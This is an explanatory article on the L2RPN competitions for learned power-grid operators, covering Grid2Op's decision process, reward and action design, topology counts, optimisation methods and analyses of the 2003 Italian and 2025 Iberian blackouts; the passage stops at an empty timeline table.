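# Learning to run a power network: what trustworthy operation requires from learned agents

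## What does running a power network involve?

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated high-voltage electricity grid. RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, started the series in 2019. Each program has to keep the grid in service for days or weeks of simulated time while demand, wind and solar output vary and, in most editions, lines fail. A single overload can lead to a blackout if it isn't corrected. Researchers use the competitions, and the benchmarks they have since built on the same simulator, to test whether a program can make long sequences of safe decisions in infrastructure that a whole country depends on.

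### The grid and its parts

A transmission system operator (TSO) is a company that runs a high-voltage grid, such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) requires TSOs to operate and maintain the transmission system in their area, develop it where necessary, and ensure it can meet reasonable demand in the long term. Selling electricity to customers is a separate business. RTE's *key figures financial publications* list 106,440 km of line in 2025 and 2,880 substations. A TSO's operators are the people on duty in its control room.

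Power enters the grid from generators (nuclear and gas plants, dams, wind and solar farms) and leaves it at loads. On a transmission grid, a load is usually the combined consumption of a whole town or district, measured in megawatts (MW). Lines carry power between substations. A substation contains transformers, which raise or lower the voltage, and busbars, which are metal bars that lines, generators and loads connect to. All the equipment on one busbar forms a single electrical junction. Most substations have at least two busbars, so operators can split one junction into two by dividing the equipment between them.

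Transmission grids use high voltage to lose less energy. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) derive this from school physics in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a primer for L2RPN entrants. The power a line delivers is voltage times current, P = VI, and the power it loses as heat is I²R, where R is the line's resistance. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Transmission grids therefore operate at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts, and transformers lower the voltage before the power reaches homes.

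### Why nobody chooses the route

A transmission system operator cannot send the output of a particular power plant to a particular town, because current spreads over every available path. More of it takes the paths with lower impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. During a shift, operators can change which paths exist and how much power enters or leaves at each point, but not a line's impedance.

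Suppose two power plants, each producing 150 MW, feed the same substation, and two lines run from there to a city that consumes all 300 MW. The first line has half the resistance of the second, so it carries twice as much power, 200 MW compared with 100 MW. If each line can safely carry 180 MW, the first is overloaded while the second has 80 MW of spare capacity.

That 180 MW is the line's thermal limit. Current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag. If the line sags far enough, current can jump from it to the ground or to whatever is beneath it, which Kelly and colleagues name as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. The limit changes with the weather, since wind cools a line and sunshine warms it. Line loading, written ρ, is the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit, and a line is overloaded when ρ is above 1. In the example, ρ is 1.11 on the first line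 and 0.56 on the second.

Heating takes time, so a line can usually tolerate a brief overload while operators look for a remedy. If they find none, protective equipment or an operator disconnects the line, because losing it for a while is better than letting it touch something or be destroyed. The city still needs the same amount of power, so the second line now carries all 300 MW. Its loading jumps to 1.67, and it will soon disconnect too. Engineers call such a chain of disconnections a cascading failure.

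### An operator's shift

Operators watch three things at once. Line flows must stay within thermal limits. Voltage must stay near its nominal value, typically within 10% of it. Generation must match consumption at every moment. Operators monitor this balance through the grid's frequency, which is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a deviation of much more than about 2 hertz would probably bring down the entire grid.

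At the Swiss TSO, Swissgrid, at least three operators work each shift and monitor frequency, flows and voltage in real time, according to Swissgrid's *System Operations*. They divide the work. On a night shift that Swissgrid (2025) describes, one operator managed the balance between generation and consumption, comparing offers of extra energy on a European trading platform. Operators also prepare for the daily peak in demand, and when a maintenance crew needs a line out of service, they have to check that the grid can do without it throughout the job.

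Much of this work is preparing for faults that have not happened, because a grid can be within all its limits and still be one fault away from exceeding them. In the earlier example, if each plant is turned down to 120 MW and the city's demand is reduced to match, the two lines carry 160 and 80 MW, both below their 180 MW limit. But if lightning takes out the first line, the second has to carry all 240 MW, a loading of 1.33. TSOs guard against this with N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. To meet this requirement with only these two lines, the plants could send the city no more than 180 MW.

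Under the European Union's regulation on system operation, a grid is in its "normal state" if it would stay within limits after any failure on an agreed list, counting the remedies that operators have available. If a listed failure would break a limit even after those remedies, the grid is in the "alert state", even though nothing has gone wrong yet. N-1 security therefore depends partly on how quickly and how well someone can respond.

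Each TSO uses computers to simulate the failures on its list. The regulation requires this at least every 15 minutes, and Swissgrid does it every five. According to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*, MISO, which runs the grid across parts of 15 US states and in Manitoba, checks about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes. Detailed models are too slow for that many cases, so the industry uses simpler ones that leave out voltage.

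### Cheap remedies and costly ones

When a check finds a problem, operators choose among remedies with very different costs. The cheapest are topology actions, which switch a line in or out or change which busbar equipment connects to. In the 300 MW case, where the first line is overloaded, an operator could put one plant and the first line on one busbar, and the other plant and the second line on the other. Each line then carries 150 MW, and ρ is 0.83 on both. The plants run as before, the city receives the same power, and the TSO owes no payments.

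With this arrangement, if either line fails, the plant behind it has no other route for its power and the city loses half its supply. A topology action can therefore relieve an overload without making the grid any safer against the next fault. The European regulation reflects this by directing TSOs to prefer the most effective and economical remedy, but also to weigh the risk that the switching itself might cause a failure or short circuit.

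Redispatch means changing the planned output of controllable generators. Here the operators could reduce the two plants' output by 120 MW in total and ask a generator on the city's side of the lines to produce 120 MW more. That clears the overload and restores N-1 security, but the TSO has to compensate the producers, and the replacement power usually costs more. Curtailment, or cutting the output of wind or solar farms, also costs money and wastes low-carbon electricity. Operators disconnect customers only as a last resort.

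Operators use only a fraction of the cheap options available to them, because there are so many. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) calculate in *MARL2GRID-TR* that a substation with two busbars and seven pieces of equipment has 63 possible rearrangements. A single large substation can have more than 65,000, and nobody can simulate all of these in the minutes available. Artelys, a software company that has competed in L2RPN, writes in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that operators rely mainly on experience and simulation tools. Much of the case for learned agents is that a program might find useful switching actions that people have no time to look for.

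### Why wind and solar power make it harder

Operators' experience is most useful when future conditions resemble past ones, as they did for most of the twentieth century. Large plants burning coal, oil or gas stood near the cities they served, and operators could tell them how much to produce. Wind and solar farms are often far from consumers, so their power travels further over the grid, and their output depends on the weather. A solar farm, for example, produces nothing during a winter demand peak at six in the evening. The TSO makes a plan the day before using forecasts, and when the forecasts are wrong, operators have to depart from the plan in real time. Flow patterns also shift, so the switching that worked last month may not work today.

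Operators also have fewer easy remedies than before. In the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) cite projections by TenneT that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of sources that operators can control falls by about 40%. New lines would help, but Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, point to public resistance to building them. They also argued that flat consumption had limited investment by stopping TSOs' revenues from growing. The Dutch projection suggests that flat consumption is becoming less of an obstacle, though growing demand puts more strain on existing lines.

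Marot and colleagues' simulated grid illustrates the new pattern. Across 50 month-long winter scenarios, overloads occurred mostly on weekdays, in the evening peak but also around midday, when solar output was highest. Wednesdays had 3,230 overloads in the evening period, 2,302 around midday and none in the small hours. The designers set the thermal limits so that overloads would occur, so the totals can't be used as estimates for France. The midday cluster is still informative because it results from generation as well as demand.

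### Agents that learn by trial and error

In this field, an agent is a program that observes the grid and chooses or proposes actions. Its policy is the part that turns an observation into a choice, and can be a list of rules, a neural network, or a mixture. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

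The last two words matter, as the overloaded line shows. In the 2019 competition a line earned 1 − ρ² points at each time step while its loading was below 1, and nothing once it was overloaded. With the busbars joined, the first line in the example earns nothing and the second 0.69. With the busbars split, the two lines earn 0.61 between them. An agent that looked only at the next step would therefore leave the overload alone. But the 2019 rules gave an agent two time steps to clear an overload before the line disconnected, and a cascading failure reduced the score for the entire scenario to zero. An agent that has been through this often enough should come to prefer the split, even if nobody has written that rule into it. (The usual mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process.)

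Learning this way involves causing a great many blackouts, so the training has to take place in a simulator.

### The L2RPN competitions

RTE's researchers first presented the idea in 2018 at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. L2RPN's *Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* credits the inspiration to Learning to Run, a 2017 contest in which agents learned to make a simulated body walk and run without falling.

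Since 2020 the series has run on Grid2Op, an open-source Python simulation framework developed by RTE. According to LF Energy's *Grid2Op*, the framework is now an incubation-stage project of that open-source foundation. At each five-minute step, the agent sees the flows, generation, consumption and how everything connects, and it may simulate an action before committing to it. Grid2Op then computes the new flows. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically and stays out for a set time. By default the agent may change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. The game ends when any load or generator loses its connection to the grid.

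The simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and consumption, so a competing agent has a narrower job than an operator and mostly has to keep line loadings down. The basic rules also don't require N-1 security. The organisers later approximated that requirement by adding an opponent, a part of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning.

The 2019 edition used a small standard test grid with 14 substations, allowed only topology actions, and ran on an earlier simulator called pypownet. Researchers still use that grid, as in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). There were two competitions in 2020. The first used a 36-substation grid with planned maintenance. The second added redispatch and curtailment and had two tracks, one with the opponent and the other with a 118-substation grid. The 2021 edition, "with trust", asked agents to raise an alarm when they needed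 an operator's help. This fit the organisers' aim, stated in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), of building assistants for operators instead of a fully autonomous system. The 2022 edition, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), moved to a future energy mix with far more wind and solar power, very little fossil fuel, and batteries.

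There were again two competitions in 2023. One, in Delft, reused the 2022 problem and began in June, according to CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023). In the other, run by RTE and the Île-de-France region, agents managed a 118-substation grid divided into three zones and had to warn of line failures they might not be able to handle. *AI Competitions*, an announcement by the European research project AI4REALNET, describes plans for another Grid2Op contest in 2026, along with contests for railways and air traffic.

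## Why is grid operation posed as a sequential decision problem?

An operator's decision affects which decisions are available later. After rearranging a substation, operators may have to wait before rearranging it again, and a power plant needs time to raise its output. A mistake can also look harmless for hours. Grid2Op therefore models grid operation as a Markov decision process (MDP).

### The parts of the decision process

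An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r for each transition. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and applies at every five-minute step, a reward an hour ahead counts for 89% of an immediate one, and a reward a day ahead for only 6%. Many entrants consult the learned policy only when some line's loading passes a threshold, and otherwise leave the grid alone. As van der Sar and colleagues note, this produces a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. Discounting can then apply once per decision, so the agent gives more weight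 to what happens hours later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still affects what happens next. In Grid2Op, the state includes flows, voltages, production, consumption, the date and time, and which busbar each piece of equipment connects to. It also includes counters for how long each line has been overloaded and how long the agent must wait before acting on each line or substation again. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini et al.) describes the 14-substation grid with 473 numbers and the 118-substation grid with 4,460.

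Strictly speaking, the state also includes future demand and generation, because Grid2Op reads them for the whole episode from a table prepared in advance. The agent normally sees only the current row. Grid2Op's documentation describes this either as a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden, or as an ordinary MDP in which the next row is drawn at random. Either way, the agent has to act without knowing future demand or weather.

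Topology actions are discrete, since a line is connected or not, and a generator is on one busbar or the other. Redispatch, curtailment and battery use are continuous, with roughly one number to choose per generator or battery. The 36-substation grid in the second 2020 competition had more than 70,000 discrete actions and 40 continuous quantities, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*.

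To find the next state, Grid2Op solves an AC (alternating-current) power flow. The solver uses the power entering and leaving at each point and the grid's connections to find the voltages at which power balances at every junction, then calculates the flow on each line. The power flow equations are nonlinear. The DC approximation, which is common, replaces them with linear equations that leave out voltage limits and reactive power, the part of the power that swings back and forth without doing useful work. Grid2Op offers this approximation as a faster but less precise option for early training.

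Entrants can design their own reward, which need not match the competition's score. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) gives its agent 2 − ρ at each step, where ρ is the highest line loading on the grid, but only 2 − 2ρ once ρ reaches 0.95. The reward drops from 1.06 at a loading of 0.94 to 0.08 at 0.96, which creates a strong incentive to stay below the threshold. The agent also earns 500 points for reaching the end of the episode and loses 300 for ending it early. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed with several TSOs, uses a weighted sum of three terms, for staying in operation, keeping lines below their limits and avoiding expensive redispatch.

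An episode in the second 2020 competition lasted a week, or 2,016 steps of five minutes. RL2Grid's episodes last a month. An episode ends early if any demand goes unmet, but since version 1.11.0, Grid2Op has given users the option to continue after an agent disconnects a load or generator (ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, 2026).

### One time step from start to finish

In the earlier example, each plant sends 150 MW and the first of the two 180 MW lines is overloaded. If the agent decides to split the plants' substation so that each plant has its own line, Grid2Op goes through the following steps.

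1. It checks whether the rules allow the action. If they don't, perhaps because the agent rearranged the same substation ten minutes ago, Grid2Op does nothing instead. Here the action is legal.
2. It reads the next values for demand and planned generation. The city now needs 306 MW, and each plant produces 153 MW.
3. It calculates each generator's output, including any redispatch, curtailment or battery use. If the result is physically impossible for some generator, the episode ends. The agent has asked for no such changes.
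4. It applies the new layout, along with any maintenance or line failure, and solves the power flow. If the solver finds no solution, the episode ends. Here each line carries 153 MW, a loading of 0.85.
5. It disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long, or whose flow is so far above the limit that it must disconnect at once. It then solves the power flow again, and repeats this until no more lines disconnect. A cascading failure can therefore run its course within a single step.
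6. It records the new flows and voltages and updates the counters. The first line's overload counter returns to zero, and the waiting time for the substation begins. The agent receives its reward and the next observation.

If the agent had done nothing, the first line would have carried 204 MW, a loading of 1.13, and its overload counter would have gone up by one. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line is disconnected by default after two steps above its limit and stays out for ten steps (50 minutes). The allowed number of overloaded steps varies between environments. MARL2GRID-TR disconnects a line after more than three.

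### How one decision limits the next

Marot and colleagues argue that if agents could change anything at any moment, and overloads never led to disconnections, operating the grid would mostly be a contextual bandit problem rather than a sequential one. In this simpler kind of problem, an agent observes the situation, picks an action and receives a reward, but the action does not affect later situations. Demand and weather would still change, but the agent could choose the best layout for each moment separately.

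The operating rules limit how quickly an agent can change the grid. After an agent switches a line or rearranges a substation, it usually has to wait three steps before acting on the same equipment again. Grid2Op's *Introduction* gives two reasons for this. Frequent use wears out circuit breakers faster, and some equipment cannot open or close more than once every five or ten minutes. An agent can also normally rearrange only one substation per step, so changing the layout at four substations takes at least four steps, or 20 minutes, and the grid has to keep operating in every intermediate layout.

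Generators also have ramp limits, which cap how much their output can change from one step to the next. In the earlier example, clearing the overload and restoring N-1 security required 120 MW of extra generation on the city's side. If the generator there can add 10 MW per step, this takes an hour, but the overloaded line disconnects after ten minutes, so the agent has to start raising output well before the overload appears. Ramp limits can also end an episode directly. Grid2Op's documentation describes an agent that curtails renewable output and uses batteries in a way that requires other generators to add 110 MW in one step. If they can add only 100 MW, the episode ends by default.

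A layout that solves one problem can also cause the next. In an extreme case, one of the two plants is a wind farm. Five minutes after the agent splits the substation, the wind farm's output rises to 200 MW, the other plant's falls to 60 MW, and the city needs 260 MW. If the busbars were still joined, the lines would carry 173 and 87 MW, both within their limits. With the busbars split, one line has to carry all of the wind farm's output, which raises its loading to 1.11. By the time the agent is allowed to rejoin the busbars, that line has disconnected. The agent could still reduce the wind farm's output, except under the topology-only rules of 2019.

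Marot and colleagues saw something similar with a greedy agent, which simulates each available action and takes the one with the best immediate result. It tended to get stuck in bad configurations. To find out what better planning could achieve, they ran the test scenarios under thousands of fixed layouts in parallel, identified the moves the rules allowed between them, and searched for the sequence with the highest total score. They illustrate why choosing greedily fails with an example in which the best sequence passes up the highest reward available at one step, because the rules allow no direct move to that layout from the previous one. The search used complete knowledge of each scenario, so no agent could carry it out during an episode.

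The same delays make learning difficult. When an episode ends in a blackout, the cause may be the last action, one from several hours earlier, or one the agent failed to take. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. An agent needs many episodes to tell these possibilities apart, and it has a great many actions to learn about.

### Counting the layouts

In a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, each of the seven elements can connect to either of two busbars, which gives 2⁷ = 128 assignments. Swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing electrically, so there are 64 different layouts. One is the reference layout, with everything on the same busbar, leaving 63 alternatives.

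Seven of the alternatives end the episode because they leave one or more of the two generators and the load on a busbar with no line to the rest of the grid (2³ − 1 = 7 combinations). That leaves 56 usable alternatives, or 57 layouts including the reference. Four of the 56 put a single line alone on a busbar. This is allowed in Grid2Op but discouraged, although it can sometimes help with voltage.

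Chauhan and colleagues give the general formula. With N elements in total, of which G are generators and L are loads, the number of valid layouts is

2^(N−1) − 2^(G+L) + 1.

For the example, this gives 64 − 8 + 1 = 57. Grid2Op's code for listing layouts applies the same two tests, removing mirror images and requiring at least one line on each busbar in use. Two benchmark papers cite Chauhan and colleagues but give different figures for this substation. The figure of 63 mentioned earlier, from MARL2GRID-TR, includes the seven layouts that cut equipment off. RL2Grid gives 55 because its formula ends in −1 instead of +1. The differences hardly matter in practice, but action counts from different benchmarks may follow different conventions.

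The number of possible layouts for a substation roughly doubles with each element connected to it. One substation in the 36-substation grid has twelve lines, four generators and a load, which gives it 65,505 valid layouts. Grid2Op's developers have counted the possibilities for whole grids, both when an agent can rearrange every substation at once and under the usual limit of one substation per step.

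| Grid | Lines | Layouts of the whole grid (approximate) | Choices when changing one substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 20 | 1.4 billion | 179 |
| 36 substations | 59 | 1.88 × 10²¹ | 66,811 |
| 118 substations | 186 | 3.88 × 10⁷⁶ | 72,150 |

The last column grows little between the two larger grids because the 36-substation grid is part of the 118-substation one, and both contain the substation with 17 elements. That substation accounts for about 98% of the choices on the smaller grid and 91% on the larger. If the agent may also switch one line in the same step, the larger grid offers about 13.4 million combinations, compared with at most 361 options for a move in the board game Go.

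The one-substation limit makes each decision manageable, but the agent can still reach most of the 3.88 × 10⁷⁶ layouts by changing one substation at a time. Much of the difficulty therefore moves from the single decision to the sequence. Real grids are even larger. Grid2Op's developers mention grids with more than 10,000 substations, some with five or six busbars.

### Testing an action before taking it

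Grid2Op's "simulate" function lets an agent test an action on the current state and see the resulting flows before taking it, much as operators check a switching action with their own tools. Nearly all successful entrants have relied on it. In 2020, the ten highest-placed teams in both tracks of the second competition used it. One of the two winning teams in 2019 did not, and its agent acted only on what it had learned.

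The function uses computing time, which the competitions limit. In 2019 agents had 20 minutes to finish a scenario, ten times as long as a do-nothing agent took. In 2020 the limit was 30 minutes. Grid2Op can also cap the number of simulations per step or per episode, though by default it doesn't.

The release notes for recent versions of Grid2Op report about 1,220 steps per second on a laptop for the 118-substation grid when the agent does nothing. At that speed, testing all 72,150 substation choices takes about a minute. An operator could wait that long, but repeating the test at each of the 2,016 steps in a week would take more than 30 hours. Testing every two-step sequence just once would take more than a week, because there are roughly 900 million of them, even leaving out those that act on the same substation twice. Agents that simulate therefore need a way to choose a few promising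 actions first, and a learned policy often does this.

The function also cannot show what will happen in the future, and more computing time would not change that. In 2019 agents received a forecast of production and consumption for the next step, with random errors of 5%. Newer versions of Grid2Op allow simulation over longer horizons, but these simulations still depend on forecasts. In the wind farm example, an agent that tested the split on the present state would have seen a loading of 0.83 on both lines and no sign of trouble. An agent also cannot use simulation to find out which line the opponent will disconnect next.

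### The case for optimisation

Long before anyone applied RL to the problem, power engineers had optimal power flow (OPF), which finds the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand while keeping every line and generator within its limits. In the two-line example, suppose a generator on the city's side can also supply power, but at a higher price. With the busbars joined, the first line carries two thirds of the power from the two plants, so they can send at most 270 MW before that line reaches its 180 MW limit. OPF would take 270 MW from the plants and 30 MW from the expensive generator.

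Security-constrained OPF also enforces N-1 security, which changes the answer to 180 MW from the plants and 120 MW from the city's side. Multi-period OPF solves many time steps together and includes the ramp limits that link them, so it can start raising a slow generator's output an hour before the evening peak. Operators can also carry out only the first step of each plan and solve the problem again when new data arrive, which is called model predictive control. Grid2Op's documentation lists both OPF and model predictive control among the methods users can try in the simulator.

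Links between decisions over time are not enough to justify reinforcement learning (RL). Optimal power flow (OPF) works well for redispatch. With linear power flow equations and simple cost curves, a solver can quickly find a plan and prove that it is the cheapest within the model. The full AC equations make the problem harder to solve, but the choices are still continuous.

Ordinary OPF takes the grid's layout as given, so it cannot find switching actions such as the substation split that lets the plants in the example supply all 300 MW. Including the layout requires a yes-or-no variable for each possible connection. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the resulting problem, with the AC equations included, as a nonconvex mixed-integer nonlinear problem. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case without the computing time growing explosively as the grid gets larger.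 They write that existing methods for splitting substations have at least one of four weaknesses: they take a lot of computing power, consider only a few substations, use the DC approximation, or cover only a single moment in time.

Researchers who favour optimisation have replied by making the search smaller or faster. Bastianel, Van Hertem and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Best Candidates for Busbar Splitting*, agree that analysing every substation in a large grid is intractable. They propose measures for ranking substations by how likely a split is to reduce generation costs, so that optimisation can focus on the most promising ones. *Extended superposition theorem under power grid topological changes* (2023) speeds up each test. It calculates the effect of a combined switching action from a small system of linear equations, whose size depends on the number of individual changes,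 not the size of the grid.

Elia Group, which owns TSOs in Belgium and Germany, has built a topology optimiser that works on TSOs' operational grid files. According to the software catalogue ecosyste.ms, the program searches on graphics processors and returns a set of solutions, none of which can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Elia Group's *Asset Topology* explains how the program converts these solutions into positions of real switches, which is necessary because some substations do not allow every line to connect to every busbar. Grid2Op, the simulator in which most agents learn, assumes that all substations allow this, so the optimiser is closer to real operation on this point.

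NP-hardness is also a weaker argument for RL than it may seem. It concerns finding the best layout in every case, but an operator usually needs only a good enough one, and learned agents don't reliably find the best layout either. They too choose from a shortened list of actions. Chauhan and colleagues used extensive simulation to cut roughly 70,000 topology actions to 240 before training, so their agent can never take any useful action they left out.

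The main advantage of reinforcement learning (RL) is that it does most of the computing in advance, while an optimiser has to search again whenever the situation changes. Chauhan and colleagues trained their agent on three graphics processors, with a limit of 120 hours per job. The trained agent then took about six minutes to run through 24 week-long test scenarios, though it did not complete all of them. RL also needs only a simulator that returns the result of an action, whereas an optimiser needs equations that its solver can handle, which often means simplifying them.

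An optimiser's solution satisfies every limit in its model, but a learned policy's actions are not guaranteed to do so unless something else checks them. The two methods can also be combined. The winner of the 2023 Delft competition used a learned agent for topology actions alongside convex optimisation, a class of problem that solvers handle quickly and reliably.

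## Which failures must an agent prevent?

L2RPN agents mostly work to prevent one kind of failure, the thermal cascade, in which overheated lines disconnect one after another. Many of the largest blackouts began this way. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) gives Italy's in 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006 as examples. The 2025 collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids developed differently, and an agent that monitors only line loadings would have had little warning of it.

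### A thermal cascade, step by step

Three identical lines, A, B and C, connect a group of power plants to a city that consumes 240 MW. Each line can carry 100 MW. The power divides equally, so each line carries 80 MW, a loading of 0.8.

1. Lightning strikes line A, which disconnects. The city still draws 240 MW, so B and C carry 120 MW each, and their loading rises to 1.2.
2. B and C heat up and begin to sag, but for about 15 minutes nothing else goes wrong.
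3. Nobody acts. B sags into a tree and disconnects, and C has to carry all 240 MW, a loading of 2.4.
4. Protective equipment disconnects C within seconds, and the city loses its supply.

Cutting the transfer by 40 MW during step 2 stops the cascade. If the plants produce 40 MW less and a generator on the city's side produces 40 MW more, B and C carry 100 MW each, which they can do indefinitely. Once B has disconnected, the same cut would not stop the cascade, because C would still be carrying 200 MW. Operators would then have to cut the transfer by 140 MW in a few seconds.

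The largest N-1 secure transfer is 200 MW, the amount two lines can carry if the third fails. With n identical lines, operators can load each to (n − 1)/n of its limit, which is 50% with two lines, 67% with three and 90% with ten. An 80% loading may therefore be safe on one part of a grid and risky on another.

The European rule counts available remedies, so a 240 MW transfer can be acceptable if operators have 40 MW of relief ready and can deliver it within the 15 minutes, but not if they need 20 minutes. Even after that relief, the grid is not N-1 secure, because neither B nor C could carry 200 MW alone. Operators would have to reduce the transfer to 100 MW to restore N-1 security with two lines.

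### Italy, 28 September 2003

UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline of a real thermal cascade. UCTE was then the association of continental Europe's transmission system operators.

At 03:00 Italy was importing 6,951 MW, a quarter of what it consumed, mostly from Switzerland and France. At 03:01 the Lukmanier line in Switzerland, carrying about 86% of its capacity, flashed over to a tree and disconnected. Operators tried to reconnect it at 03:08 but failed because the alternating voltages at its two ends were 42 degrees out of step. A safety device blocks reconnection across a difference that large, since the jolt could damage nearby generators.

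Much of the power had moved to another Swiss line, the San Bernardino, raising its loading to about 110%. The investigators calculated that the wires would reach their maximum temperature of 80°C in about 15 minutes, using the recorded current, an assumed air temperature of 10°C and a light wind. The operators therefore had until roughly 03:17.

ETRANS, which coordinated the Swiss grid, phoned the Italian TSO at 03:11 and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. The cut took effect at 03:21, about four minutes too late, and was too small in any case. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line also flashed over to a tree. A third line disconnected four seconds later, and within about 12 seconds Italy had lost its remaining lines to the European grid. Its frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, and the system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. The last customers waited more than 18 hours for power.

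Italy could have relieved the overload by shutting down the pumps at its pumped-storage plants, which UCTE concluded was the right response. These plants pump water uphill when power is plentiful, and they were consuming about 3,500 MW. ETRANS had counted on remedies outside Switzerland when it judged the grid N-1 secure, and the investigators agreed that the grid had complied with the rule before the first fault. But the operators did not know that the line could tolerate the overload for only 15 minutes. ETRANS had one operator on shift and no formal agreement with the Italian TSO about the pumps. After the same two lines failed together in 2000, Switzerland, France and Italy agreed to alert one another by fax, but ETRANS sent no fax and did not phone RTE.

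This emergency resembles the ones that agents face in L2RPN. Fifteen minutes is three time steps in Grid2Op, about as long as MARL2GRID-TR lets a line stay overloaded. A program that tracked the time and simulated a 300 MW cut could have shown the operators that they needed a larger one. But topology actions alone might not have been enough. Swiss operators had already split busbars at three substations to spread the flows, and the best remedy was in another country.

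### Six properties of safe operation

Operators want an agent to do more than clear overloads, and L2RPN enforces only some of the properties they care about.

| Property | Treatment in L2RPN |
|---|---|
| No sustained overload | Enforced by disconnecting the line; also scored in 2019 |
| No unserved demand | Enforced by ending the episode |
| No electrical islands | Enforced by ending the episode |
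| N-1 security | Left out; the opponent is a rough substitute |
| Limited wear on switchgear | Partly enforced by waiting times |
| A way back to a familiar topology | Left out; some agents include it |

In their discussion of RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues point out that operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating. The simulator only takes an overheated line out of service for a while, and they suggest a more realistic penalty for overloads that an agent fails to address. RL2Grid and MARL2GRID-TR also have versions that treat overloads, unserved demand and islands as formal constraints during training.

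An electrical island is a part of the grid that is cut off from the rest and has to balance its own generation and consumption. The default rules end the episode whether a failure cuts off one town or the whole country, but on a real grid the difference matters a great deal. After Italy became an island, automatic equipment stopped the pumps and disconnected some customers, which held the frequency near 49 hertz for a short time before more generators failed. Disconnecting some customers early enough can save the supply of everyone else. Agents trained under the default rules can't learn when to disconnect customers, because the episode ends as soon as they try it. Survival rate also misses the size of a failure, since it measures how long the grid stayed in operation, not how many people lost power.

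N-1 security is the most serious omission. In the three-line example, the 2019 formula gives an agent 1.67 points per step for transferring 200 MW and 1.65 points for 201 MW, although only the 200 MW transfer is secure. An agent that acts only above a loading threshold, which RL2Grid sets at 95%, would leave the three lines at 80% and look for a remedy only after one had failed.

This habit hurts the agent only if the opponent happens to disconnect a line that matters. Marchesini and colleagues therefore want future benchmarks to test every possible failure, or to use an opponent tailored to the agent under test.

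The waiting times limit wear on switchgear only loosely. With the usual wait of three steps, an agent can rearrange the same substation more than 70 times a day, and RL2Grid's reward doesn't penalize switching. A realistic limit would be hard to set because engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without degrading.

Under normal conditions, operators prefer to keep the grid in its starting layout. RL2Grid offers an optional rule that returns the grid to this layout when every line is below the threshold. The rule restores one substation per step, starting with the one that differs most from its original layout. Marchesini and colleagues added it because agents have difficulty learning to restore the layout on their own.

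The study compared recovery, which returns the grid to a familiar layout, with a simpler rule that leaves the grid alone when no line is close to its limit. On the 14-substation grid, agents trained with each of the three learning algorithms kept the grid running longer with the simpler rule. On the three larger grids, all three kept the grid running longer with recovery. Recovery may therefore help on the grids that most resemble real ones. However, none of these agents kept a larger grid running for even a third of the month on average.

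### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, UCTE's successor, ranks the collapse as Europe's worst blackout in more than two decades and the first caused by overvoltage. The 49 experts on ENTSO-E's panel came from transmission system operators, regulators and regional coordination centres.

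Voltage depends on reactive power, which engineers measure in megavars (MVAr). A surplus in one area pushes up the voltage there. An energised high-voltage line produces reactive power, but it also consumes more as its current grows, so a lightly loaded line adds to the surplus. Generators can absorb reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid to lower the voltage.

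If the voltage gets too high, relays disconnect generators to protect them. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage at the remaining generators rises further and may cause neighbouring ones to disconnect. This overvoltage cascade differs from a thermal cascade, in which each disconnection increases the flow on the remaining lines.

The lead-up to the blackout began half an hour earlier with two oscillations, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. These measures also raised the voltage, because more lines were in service and carried less current.

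From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. They were operating at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a power factor of 0.98, each megawatt of output comes with tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.2 MVAr of absorption, so a drop of 500 MW removes about 100 MVAr of absorption when the grid needs more.

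| Time | Event |
|---|---|
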